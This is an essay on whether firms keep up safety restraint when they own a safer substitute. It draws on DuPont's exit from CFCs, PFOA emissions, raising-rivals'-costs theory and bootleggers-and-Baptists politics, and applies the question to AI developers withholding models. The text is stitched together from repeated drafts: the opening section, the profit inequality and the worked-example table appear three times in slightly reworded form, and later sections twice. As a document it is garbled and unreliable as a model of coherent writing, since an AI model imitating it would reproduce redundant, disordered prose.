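# Safety restraint by firms that own the safer substitute: CFCs, other chemicals and AI

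## The claim and the economics behind it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are coolants and propellants whose chlorine destroys the ozone layer, which screens the ground from ultraviolet light. In March 1988 DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them for this reason. The company also expected to earn more from the replacements than from CFCs, as Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

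Cases like this one suggest the general claim that a firm's restraint lasts when the firm has an owned substitute. Restraint here means choosing not to make, sell or release something profitable because it is dangerous. An owned substitute is a safer product that does much of the same job and earns money for the same firm. AI developers also sometimes hold back a model they could sell, so it would be useful to know whether the claim is true and whether it applies to them.

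The claim linking a firm's lasting restraint to its ownership of a safer substitute can mean three things. The first is that owning a substitute is *necessary*, meaning that no firm keeps up its restraint for long unless it has something safer to sell. A single firm that gave up a dangerous product and stayed out without a substitute would refute this. The second is that owning a substitute is *sufficient*, meaning that a firm that has one will quit the dangerous product and stay out. A firm that had the safer product ready but kept selling the dangerous one would refute this. The third is only that owning a substitute *helps*, making lasting restraint more likely. No single case can refute this version, so it is easy to hold but not very informative until someone specifies how much the substitute helps, and in combination with what.

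All three versions concern only the firm that holds back. They don't address whether its rivals then fill the gap or whether the danger falls. A firm can keep its word for decades while a competitor sells the same chemical to the same customers.

### The firm's choice

A firm that cares only about money will hold back if

*profit on the substitute + reputational gain ≥ profit on the dangerous product − expected liability − regulatory cost*

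When the left side is larger, restraint is commercially stable because the firm would lose money by abandoning it. A firm can also keep a promise at a loss because its leaders believe in it, but then the restraint depends on them staying in charge and being able to afford it.

The inequality treats the two products as alternatives. If a firm could sell both, to different customers, the left side should include only the substitute profit it would lose by continuing to sell the dangerous product. This is often much less than its total profit from the substitute.

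Every term depends on what rivals do, most plainly the profit on the substitute. Safer products usually cost more to make, and few customers will pay more for them while rivals still sell the cheap, dangerous one. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote of the early 1980s that the CFC substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and conclude that governments had to create a market at such prices.

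Competition keeps margins on the dangerous product thin when many firms sell it, so if some leave, those that stay can charge more. A rule that cuts supply without ending it can therefore make the product more attractive to sell for a while. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the 1987 ozone treaty and the shortages following it would bring the five American CFC producers about $7 billion in profit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Congress later taxed away part of that windfall.

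The first firm to quit gets most of the reputational credit and the fifth gets very little, though a firm that stays after everyone else has left may suffer for it. The gain also depends on people noticing the harm while the responsible managers still have careers to protect. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied DuPont's decades of emissions of PFOA, a toxic and very persistent chemical used in making Teflon. By the time the news came out, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails to deter those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

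Delay shrinks the liability term even more. The inequality uses the sanction multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, discounted to the day of the decision. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was worth only $100 million in 1984, when DuPont's executives met to decide whether to go on emitting PFOA, which implies a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. Even if the executives had foreseen the full $1 billion, polluting without any abatement could have been profitable as long as they put the chance of punishment below 19 percent. Rivals also affect this term. If a dozen firms sold the same chemical, an injured person may struggle to show whose product caused the harm. But if one of them sold a safer version, the others will find it harder to argue in court that they had no alternative.

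That leaves regulatory cost, which covers both the rules a firm already faces and the rules its conduct may bring on. A firm may adopt modest restraints voluntarily to avoid being forced into stricter ones. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1999) models this behaviour. Organizing politically is costly for consumers, so a firm can discourage them from doing it by offering voluntary restraint. But one firm's restraint will not do much to prevent regulation if its competitors carry on as before.

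### A worked example

In this invented example, a dangerous product earns a firm 100. Its safer substitute earns 40 while rivals still sell the dangerous product, and 130 once a binding rule (a law or treaty, not one firm's promise) stops them. Reputation has no effect on these earnings.

| Situation | Firm earns by holding back | Firm earns by selling the dangerous product | What the firm does |
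|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, no rule | 0 | 100 | Sells |
| Substitute, no rule | 40 | 100 | Sells |
| No substitute, binding rule | 0 | 100 if the rule went away | Obeys, and lobbies for repeal |
| Substitute, binding rule | 130 | 100 if the rule went away | Obeys, and defends the rule |
| No substitute, no rule, expected liability of 80 | 0 | 20 | Sells |
| Substitute, no rule, expected liability of 80 | 40 | 20 | Holds back |
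| No substitute, no rule, expected liability of 120 | 0 | −20 | Holds back |

The second row counts against the sufficient version, because the firm owns a good substitute but doesn't switch to it, since switching would lose it 60. The last row counts against the necessary version, because a large enough liability makes the firm leave the business even though it has nothing else to sell. In this example, the substitute lowers the threshold for stopping from an expected liability of 100 to one of 60.

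In this example, owning the substitute is worth 40 to a firm that holds back, and the rule adds another 90 by removing the cheap competition. I chose the numbers so that the rule would add more than the substitute, and other numbers would give other results.

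## The claim and the economics behind it

In March 1988 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making these coolants and propellants because their chlorine destroys the ozone layer, which screens the ground from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the company also expected to earn more from the replacements.

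Cases like this one suggest that firms' restraint lasts when they have an owned substitute. Restraint here means a firm's decision not to make, sell or release something it could profit from, because it is dangerous. An owned substitute is a safer product that does much of the same job and earns money for the same firm. AI developers also sometimes hold back a model they could sell, so it would be useful to know whether the claim is true and whether it applies to them.

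The claim can mean three things. The first is that an owned substitute is *necessary*, so no firm keeps up its restraint for long unless it has something safer to sell. A single firm that gave up a dangerous product and stayed out without a substitute would refute that. The second is that an owned substitute is *sufficient*, so any firm that has one will quit the dangerous product and stay out. A single firm that had the safer product ready and kept selling the dangerous one would refute that. The third is only that an owned substitute *helps* by making lasting restraint more likely. No single case can refute this weaker version, and it isn't very informative until somebody specifies how much the substitute helps and in combination with what.

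All of this concerns the firm that holds back. Whether its rivals then fill the gap and whether the danger falls are separate questions. A firm can keep its word for decades while a competitor sells the same chemical to the same customers.

### The firm's choice

A firm that cares only about money will hold back if

*profit on the substitute + reputational gain ≥ profit on the dangerous product − expected liability − regulatory cost*

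When the left side is larger, restraint is commercially stable because the firm would lose money by abandoning it. A firm can also keep a promise at a loss because the people running it believe in it, but then the restraint depends on those people staying in charge and being able to afford the loss.

The inequality treats the two products as alternatives. If a firm could sell both, to different customers, the left side should include only the substitute profit that the firm would lose by continuing to sell the dangerous product, which may be much less than the total substitute profit.

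Every term depends on what rivals do, most plainly the profit on the substitute. If the safer product costs more to make, few customers will pay the difference while rivals still sell the cheap, dangerous one. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that at the start of the decade the CFC substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and conclude that creating a market at such prices depended on governments.

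Competition keeps margins on the dangerous product thin when many firms sell it, so if some leave, those that stay can charge more. A rule that cuts supply without ending it can therefore make the product more attractive to sell for a while. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the five American CFC producers would make about $7 billion in profit from the 1987 ozone treaty and the shortages following it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. Congress later taxed away some of that windfall.

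The first firm to quit gets most of the reputational credit and the fifth gets very little, though a firm that stays after all the others have left may suffer for it. Fear of a bad reputation also deters managers only if people notice the harm while those managers still have careers to protect. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied DuPont's decades of emissions of PFOA, a toxic and very persistent chemical used to make Teflon. By the time the news came out, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or avoided mention in the press. They conclude that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

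Delay shrinks the liability term as well. In the inequality, this term is the sanction multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, discounted to the day of the decision. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was equivalent to only $100 million in 1984, when DuPont's executives met to decide whether to go on using PFOA, which implies a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. Even if the executives had foreseen the full $1 billion, polluting without any abatement could have been profitable if they put the chance of punishment below 19 percent. Rivals also affect the liability term. An injured person may struggle to show whose chemical caused the harm if a dozen firms sold it. But if one of those firms sold a safer version, the others will find it harder to argue in court that they had no alternative.

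That leaves regulatory cost, which covers both the rules a firm already faces and those its conduct may bring on. A firm may restrain itself modestly to avoid stricter regulation. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1999), firms can deter political action by offering voluntary restraints because such action is costly for consumers. But one firm's restraint will not prevent much regulation if its competitors carry on as before.

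### A worked example

In this invented example, a dangerous product earns a firm 100. The firm's safer substitute earns 40 while rivals keep selling the dangerous product, and 130 once a binding rule (a law or treaty, not one firm's promise) stops them. Reputation doesn't affect earnings.

| Situation | Firm earns by holding back | Firm earns by selling the dangerous product | What the firm does |
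|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, no rule | 0 | 100 | Sells |
| Substitute, no rule | 40 | 100 | Sells |
| No substitute, binding rule | 0 | 100 if the rule went away | Obeys, and lobbies for repeal |
| Substitute, binding rule | 130 | 100 if the rule went away | Obeys, and defends the rule |
| No substitute, no rule, expected liability of 80 | 0 | 20 | Sells |
| Substitute, no rule, expected liability of 80 | 40 | 20 | Holds back |
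| No substitute, no rule, expected liability of 120 | 0 | −20 | Holds back |

A firm that owns a safer substitute but faces no rule will keep selling the hazardous product, because switching would cost it 60. Owning a substitute is therefore not sufficient for restraint. It is not necessary either, since a liability of 120 would drive a firm with no substitute out of the business. A substitute reduces the expected liability needed to make the firm stop selling the hazardous product from 100 to 60.

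Owning the substitute is worth 40 to a firm that holds back, and the rule adds more than twice as much, 90, by removing the cheap competition. Other numbers would give other results, so the example shows only that pursuing profit does not by itself imply either the necessary or the sufficient version of the claim. Either version could still be true of actual firms, for example if liabilities as large as 120 never arise in practice.

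A rule of this kind binds the firm as well as its rivals, so the table compares what the firm earns under the rule with what it would earn after repeal. But a firm that secretly kept selling the restricted product while everyone else obeyed might earn far more than 100, because the product would be scarce. The 130 from the substitute might not be enough to deter it from cheating, so penalties have to cover the difference.

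### Which rules last

If so much depends on the rule, it matters whether the rule lasts. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, compared environmental cases and argued that regulation works best when it brings tangible benefits to the firms it regulates. In what they call a "Stiglerian" situation, after the economist George Stigler, the regulated firms gain from the rule and its costs are spread thinly over many people. The rule tends to be stable because the firms lobby to keep it and hardly anyone has reason to fight it. In an "Olsonian" situation, after Mancur Olson, who wrote on why small groups organize better than large ones, the benefits are spread over many people and the costs fall on a few. The rule is unstable because those few have a lot to lose and organize against it, while most of the beneficiaries don't organize to defend it.

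The ozone treaty looks Stiglerian, because fewer than half a dozen large producers stood to gain from it, while the cost fell on buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners, and the coolant was a small part of the price of those products. But the same rule can have both Stiglerian supporters and Olsonian opponents within one industry. In the invented example, the firm with a substitute gains 30 from the rule and supports it, while a rival with no substitute loses its whole 100 and opposes it.

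Oye and Maxwell would use compensation to turn the second situation into something like the first. A rival paid at least 100 no longer has a reason to fight. In an earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) write more bluntly of "cartelization by regulation" in the Stiglerian case and "buying off powerful potential losers" in the Olsonian one. They call themselves moderately optimistic, but admit that their optimism rests on the perverse observation that the environment gains through firms' pursuit of privileged profits and subsidies. Consumers and would-be competitors may bear the cost. Another drawback, by the same reasoning, is that a firm that defends a rule because it protects the substitute will also want to defend the substitute, even if that turns out to be harmful in its own way.

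### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can want a rule because of its effect on other firms, and economists have a standard explanation for this. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) consider one dominant firm with many small competitors. Anything that raises the small firms' production costs leads them to produce less. Customers then turn to the dominant firm, which can raise its price, sell more, or both. The rivals need not go bankrupt, and the dominant firm need not sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and government regulation among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and they note that a mandatory standard might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

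The strategy may well raise the dominant firm's costs too. It still pays if the price that customers will give for the firm's original output rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman's condition amounts to saying that this price rise is

*Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))*

where *ΔMC* is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and *e* and *f* measure how strongly buyers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. Take a dominant firm with half the market, and set *e* at 0.5 and *f* at 1. A rule that adds 10 to the rivals' costs then lifts the price by 5, and the dominant firm profits if its own costs go up by less than 5. If buyers cannot do without the product at all, *e* is zero and the price rises by the full 10.

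A firm can use a safer product to get such a rule. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models a regulator who announces a standard, waits to see what technology firms develop, and then revises the standard in response. Inventing something cleaner has a drawback for the inventor, because the regulator will then demand more (Puller calls this the "ratchet" effect). A monopolist in the model foresees this and invents nothing. When two firms compete, each has a reason to innovate, because a tighter standard also hurts whichever firm is behind. In Puller's simulation, society gets 83 percent of the gain that ideal regulation would bring when there is a monopolist, and 99 percent when there are two firms.

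The result depends on the technology staying with its inventor. In Puller's model, when four-fifths of each firm's advance spills over to the other, neither invests. Ownership matters because a safer product that every competitor can copy gives no firm an edge, and so no special reason to push for the rule. Puller warns that the figures are sensitive to the equations behind them, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

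## The claim and the economics behind it

In March 1988 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making these coolants and propellants because their chlorine destroys the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The company also expected to earn more from the replacements, as Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

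Cases like this one suggest the general claim that restraint lasts when a firm has an owned substitute. Restraint here means a firm's decision not to make, sell or release something because it is dangerous, even though it would be profitable. An owned substitute is a safer product that does much of the same job and earns money for the same firm. AI developers also sometimes hold back a model they could sell, so it would be useful to know whether the claim is true and whether it applies to them.

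The claim can mean three different things. The first is that an owned substitute is *necessary*, so no firm keeps up its restraint for long unless it has something safer to sell. A single firm that gave up a dangerous product and stayed out with nothing to replace it would refute this. The second is that an owned substitute is *sufficient*, so any firm that has one will quit the dangerous product and stay out. A firm that had the safer product ready but kept selling the dangerous one would refute this. The third is only that an owned substitute *helps* by making lasting restraint more likely. No single case can refute this weaker version, and it is not very informative until someone says how much the substitute helps, and in combination with what.

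All of this concerns the firm that holds back. Whether its rivals fill the gap and whether the danger falls are separate questions, because a firm can keep its word for decades while a competitor sells the same chemical to the same customers.

### The firm's choice

A firm that cares only about money will hold back if

*profit on the substitute + reputational gain ≥ profit on the dangerous product − expected liability − regulatory cost*

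When the left side is larger, restraint is commercially stable because the firm would lose money by abandoning it. A firm can also keep a promise at a loss because its leaders believe in the promise, but then the restraint depends on those leaders staying in charge and the firm being able to afford the loss.

The inequality treats the two products as alternatives. If a firm could sell both, to different customers, the left side should include only the substitute profit it would lose by continuing to sell the dangerous product, which may be much less than its total profit from the substitute.

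Every term depends on what rivals do, most plainly the profit on the substitute. If the safer product costs more to make, few customers will pay the difference while rivals still offer the cheap, dangerous one. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that at the start of the decade the CFC substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Maxwell and Briscoe report projected prices of five to ten times those of the main CFCs, and conclude that creating a market at such prices depended on governments.

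The dangerous product becomes more profitable as firms stop selling it, because the remaining sellers face less competition and can charge more. A rule that cuts supply without ending it can therefore make the product more attractive to sell for a while. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, began as such a rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the treaty and the resulting shortages would bring the five American CFC producers about $7 billion in profit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

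The first firm to stop making a harmful product gets most of the credit and the fifth gets very little, though a firm that continues after all the others have stopped may damage its reputation. Fear of a bad reputation also restrains managers only if people notice the harm while those managers still have careers to protect. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied DuPont, which for decades emitted PFOA, a toxic and very persistent chemical it used to make Teflon. By the time the news came out, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. They conclude that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

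Delay shrinks the liability term as well. The inequality uses the sanction multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, discounted to the day of the decision. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was worth only $100 million in 1984, when DuPont's executives met to decide whether to go on using PFOA. That implies a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. Even if the executives had foreseen the full billion, polluting without any abatement could have made financial sense as long as they put the chance of punishment below 19 percent. Rivals also affect the liability term. If a dozen firms sold the same chemical, an injured person may struggle to show whose it was. But if one of them sold a safer version, the others will find it harder to argue in court that they had no alternative.

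That leaves regulatory cost, which includes the cost of existing rules and of any new rules a firm's conduct may prompt. A firm may adopt modest restraints to avoid being forced into stricter ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1999) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, where political action is costly for consumers, so firms can deter it by offering voluntary restraints. But one firm's restraint will do little to prevent regulation if its competitors don't change their behaviour.

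### A worked example

In an invented example, a firm can sell a dangerous product and earn 100, or sell a safer substitute. The substitute earns 40 while rivals still sell the dangerous product, and 130 once a binding rule (a law or treaty, not one firm's promise) stops them. These figures exclude any effect of reputation.

| Situation | Firm earns by holding back | Firm earns by selling the dangerous product | What the firm does |
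|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, no rule | 0 | 100 | Sells |
| Substitute, no rule | 40 | 100 | Sells |
| No substitute, binding rule | 0 | 100 if the rule went away | Obeys, and lobbies for repeal |
| Substitute, binding rule | 130 | 100 if the rule went away | Obeys, and defends the rule |
| No substitute, no rule, expected liability of 80 | 0 | 20 | Sells |
| Substitute, no rule, expected liability of 80 | 40 | 20 | Holds back |
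| No substitute, no rule, expected liability of 120 | 0 | −20 | Holds back |

Owning a safer substitute is not sufficient for restraint, because a firm that faces no rule will keep selling the more dangerous product if switching would cost it 60. Nor is a substitute necessary, since a liability of 120 drives a firm out of the business even when it has nothing else to sell. A substitute does lower the expected liability needed to make the firm stop, from 100 to 60.

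In this example, owning the substitute is worth 40 to a firm that holds back, and the rule adds another 90 by removing the cheap competition. Other numbers would give other results, so the example shows only that neither the necessary nor the sufficient version of the claim follows from the logic of profit. Either could still be true of actual firms, for example if liabilities as large as 120 never arise in practice.

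A rule of this kind binds the firm as well as its rivals, so the table compares the firm's earnings under the rule with its earnings after repeal. A firm might still be tempted to cheat, because if it secretly kept selling the product while everyone else obeyed, scarcity might let it earn far more than 100. If cheating would earn it more than the 130 from the substitute, penalties have to cover the difference.

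### Which rules last

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, used a set of environmental cases to argue that regulation works best when it brings tangible benefits to the regulated firms. In what they call a "Stiglerian" situation, after the economist George Stigler, those firms gain from the rule and its costs are spread thinly over many people. The rule tends to be stable because the firms lobby to keep it and hardly anyone has reason to fight it. In an "Olsonian" situation, after Mancur Olson, who wrote on why small groups organize better than large ones, the benefits are spread over many people and the costs fall on a few. The rule is unstable because those few have a lot to lose and mobilize against it, while most of the beneficiaries don't mobilize to defend it.

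The CFC phaseout seems to fit Stigler's theory of regulation. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, fewer than half a dozen major producers stood to gain, and the cost fell on buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners, for whom the coolant was a small part of the price. But the same rule can help some firms in an industry and hurt others. In the invented example, the firm with a substitute gains 30 from the rule and will support it, while a rival with no substitute loses its entire 100 and will oppose it.

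Oye and Maxwell's remedy for the Olsonian case is compensation. A rival paid at least 100 no longer has a reason to resist. In an earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) write more bluntly of "cartelization by regulation" where firms gain from a rule, and of "buying off powerful potential losers" where they do not. Consumers and would-be competitors may end up paying. By the same reasoning, a firm that defends a rule because it protects the substitute will also want to defend the substitute, even if that turns out to be harmful in its own way.

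### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can want a rule because the rule hurts its competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) consider one dominant firm surrounded by many small competitors. If the small firms' production costs rise, they produce less. Customers then turn to the dominant firm, which can raise its price, sell more, or both. The dominant firm can benefit even if its rivals stay in business, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman list government regulation as one way to raise rivals' costs, and note that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

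Often the rule will raise the dominant firm's costs too. It still pays if the price that customers will give for the firm's original output rises by more than the firm's own average cost. Salop and Scheffman's condition implies a price rise of

*Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))*

where *ΔMC* is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and *e* and *f* measure how strongly buyers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. Take a dominant firm with half the market, and set *e* at 0.5 and *f* at 1. A rule that adds 10 to the rivals' costs then lifts the price by 5, and the dominant firm profits if its own costs go up by less than 5. If buyers will take the same amount at any price, *e* is zero and the price rises by the full 10.

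A firm can use a safer product to get such a rule. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models a regulator who announces a standard, waits to see what technology firms develop, and then revises the standard. This discourages firms from inventing something cleaner, because the regulator will respond by demanding more. In Puller's simulation, a monopolist foresees this and invents nothing, and society gets 83 percent of the largest possible gain from regulation. With two competing firms the figure is 99 percent. Each firm innovates because its rival could otherwise get ahead and bring on a standard that hurts the firm left behind.

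This works only while the technology stays with its inventor. In Puller's model, when four-fifths of each firm's advance leaks to the other, neither invests. Puller warns that the exact figures depend heavily on the equations, but the direction makes sense. If every competitor can copy a safer product, it gives no firm an edge or a special reason to push for the rule, so ownership of the substitute matters.

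### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that wants a rule in order to hurt its competitors can hardly say so in public, so it needs allies with a better reason. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Yandle illustrated this with the American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission at the time, and had been surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

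Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* made the stronger claim that durable social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists supply an argument that politicians can use in public, and the bootleggers supply money. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. One of his examples has the structure of Salop and Scheffman's model. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to protect the northern spotted owl, while the same conservation effort closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81 percent higher than a year earlier.

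But the two groups want different things. Bootleggers would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they want less competition and do not care whether anyone drinks less. Yandle's example is a 1977 law that required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, including those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated the law, although in some places it did not improve the air. A rule that suits the owner of a substitute may therefore last a long time while doing little to reduce the danger.

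### Chemical and AI terms

CFCs were popular because they are non-toxic, non-flammable and stable. But their stability also lets them drift up intact to the stratosphere, where a single chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. Three families of replacements followed. HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) still contain chlorine but do less harm to ozone. HCFC-123, for example, has under 2 percent of the effect on ozone of CFC-12, a common refrigerant. HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) contain no chlorine and spare the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The best known is HFC-134a. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont was already relying heavily on it in 1988. HFOs (hydrofluoroolefins) break down quickly in the air and warm the climate far less than HFCs. A drop-in substitute is a replacement that customers can use with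 little or no change to their equipment or methods.

Methyl bromide, PFOS and PFOA also come up later. Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops, and its bromine destroys ozone much as chlorine does. PFOS and PFOA are fluorine compounds that hardly break down in nature and build up in human blood. Manufacturers used PFOS in stain repellents and firefighting foam, and PFOA mainly to make non-stick coatings.

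A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its abilities reside in its weights, the numbers that training produces. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and get answers. The developer can then monitor use, refuse some requests and cut customers off. Partial restraint is easier with AI than with a chemical, because a firm can withhold the weights but sell access, or sell access only to a few customers.

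The safer product might be a weaker or more tightly guarded version of the same model. It might also be a narrow system, built for one kind of task and without broad abilities, or a verified system, which has been mathematically proved to have a safety property under stated assumptions. Each counts as an owned substitute only if it does much of what customers wanted the dangerous model to do and the developer earns money from it.

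## DuPont and the end of CFCs, 1974 to 1996

### The ozone theory and the aerosol ban

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. It sold CFCs under the name Freon. Their largest use was as the propellant in spray cans. CFCs were a bulk commodity, and DuPont's size gave it a large cost advantage over its rivals.

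In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere splits CFCs and releases their chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst and isn't used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. *The Montreal Protocol* (Ogden 1988) cites Rowland's estimate of 100,000 per atom. The common CFCs stay in the air for 75 to 185 years, so the ozone layer would need more than a century to recover even if all CFC production stopped at once.

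DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years while scientists tested the theory, and it helped to pay for the research. The critical paper *Du Pont* quotes a New York Times advertisement of June 1975 in which the company declared that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone loss. (*DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, a 2019 history of the company, dates the promise to 1974.) The promise committed DuPont to very little, because it had no deadline and no threshold for how much ozone loss would count, and DuPont would judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

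In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer and large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In March 1978 three federal agencies banned CFC propellants, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). These changes came too quickly for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market.

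European governments rejected the American approach. ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe put the American producers' loss at about 20 percent of the global market. DuPont had therefore lost a large part of its business to a national rule that did not affect its foreign rivals. World CFC production fell for a while, but use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam kept growing, and by 1986 output was back at its mid-1970s level.

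### The economics of CFCs and their replacements

The loss of the aerosol business left American producers with more capacity than they needed. They could not raise prices much, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. It cut manufacturing costs, but not enough to restore its profits. By 1987 CFCs brought in only 2 percent of the company's revenue. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls CFCs a reliable source of profit, but with below-average margins.

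The replacements looked like a better business than CFCs. Each one required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which small producers could not match. Maxwell and Briscoe describe them as specialty chemicals, which sell in smaller volumes at higher margins. The big firms also planned to specialize in different compounds, so they would compete less with each other. The replacements were projected to cost five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, so revenue could grow even while volume shrank. If half the customers left for other technologies and the other half paid five times as much, revenue would be two and a half times as large.

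Most users could afford these prices because they needed so little of the chemical. Ogden cites an EPA estimate that the world used about 2.5 billion pounds of CFCs and related chemicals in 1986, and the Los Angeles Times valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988, or roughly a dollar a pound. If a refrigerator holds half a pound of coolant, a tenfold price increase would raise the cost of the coolant from 50 cents to $5, in an appliance that sells for several hundred dollars.

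But manufacturers had little reason to pay the extra $4.50 voluntarily. American factories produced 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers in 1987, so on the same assumption the switch would have cost the industry about $37 million a year, plus the cost of redesigning its compressors. The buyer gets nothing in return, since the ozone layer protects everyone equally, including people who bought a cheaper model. A manufacturer that switched alone would have had higher costs than its competitors and gained very little. Under a binding rule, all manufacturers face the same increase and can pass it on to buyers.

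The aerosol companies had switched from CFCs without a rule requiring it, but switching was easier for them than for refrigerator makers. Spray cans work well with cheap hydrocarbon propellants, and shoppers could stop buying brands that still used CFCs. Refrigerator makers had no such substitute for the CFCs in their cooling circuits and did not face the same pressure from shoppers.

Users worried about the equipment they already owned. Americans had more than $135 billion worth of products that relied on CFCs, and much of it would need refilling for years. A sudden end to supplies could force owners to scrap working air conditioners. Manufacturers and their customers therefore cared more about the date of a phaseout than about the price of the new chemicals.

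### Support for a global limit

For several years, further rules seemed unlikely. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its restrictions beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to fight the proposal. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent in an earlier report to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration did not want new regulation either, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

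In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and it was unclear at first whether CFCs had caused it, but the discovery revived the debate over CFCs. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and EPA officials said publicly that only an 85 percent reduction in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up.

Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in the summer of 1986. Steed was the environmental manager of the Freon division, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist hired a few years earlier. They found that if CFC production kept growing, ozone would decline significantly under almost every scenario they tested. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed also believed that strict American rules were inevitable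 unless the industry acted first.

In September 1986 DuPont issued a statement, signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, that it now supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions worldwide. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels. It argued that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth, and might not be able to for decades, so a limit would be prudent in the meantime.

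According to the same statement, neither customers nor regulators had given producers a reason to commercialize the alternatives, but with the right incentives they could be on sale in volume in about five years. This amounted to a request for a rule that would make the substitutes worth selling. It also helped people who wanted stronger measures, because an industry that could replace CFCs in five years could not easily argue for keeping them indefinitely.

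Even a cap on CFC growth would have pushed growing industries towards the replacements, because makers of air conditioners will not design new models around a coolant that may run short. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont understood this, and that supporting a freeze already implied an eventual phaseout.

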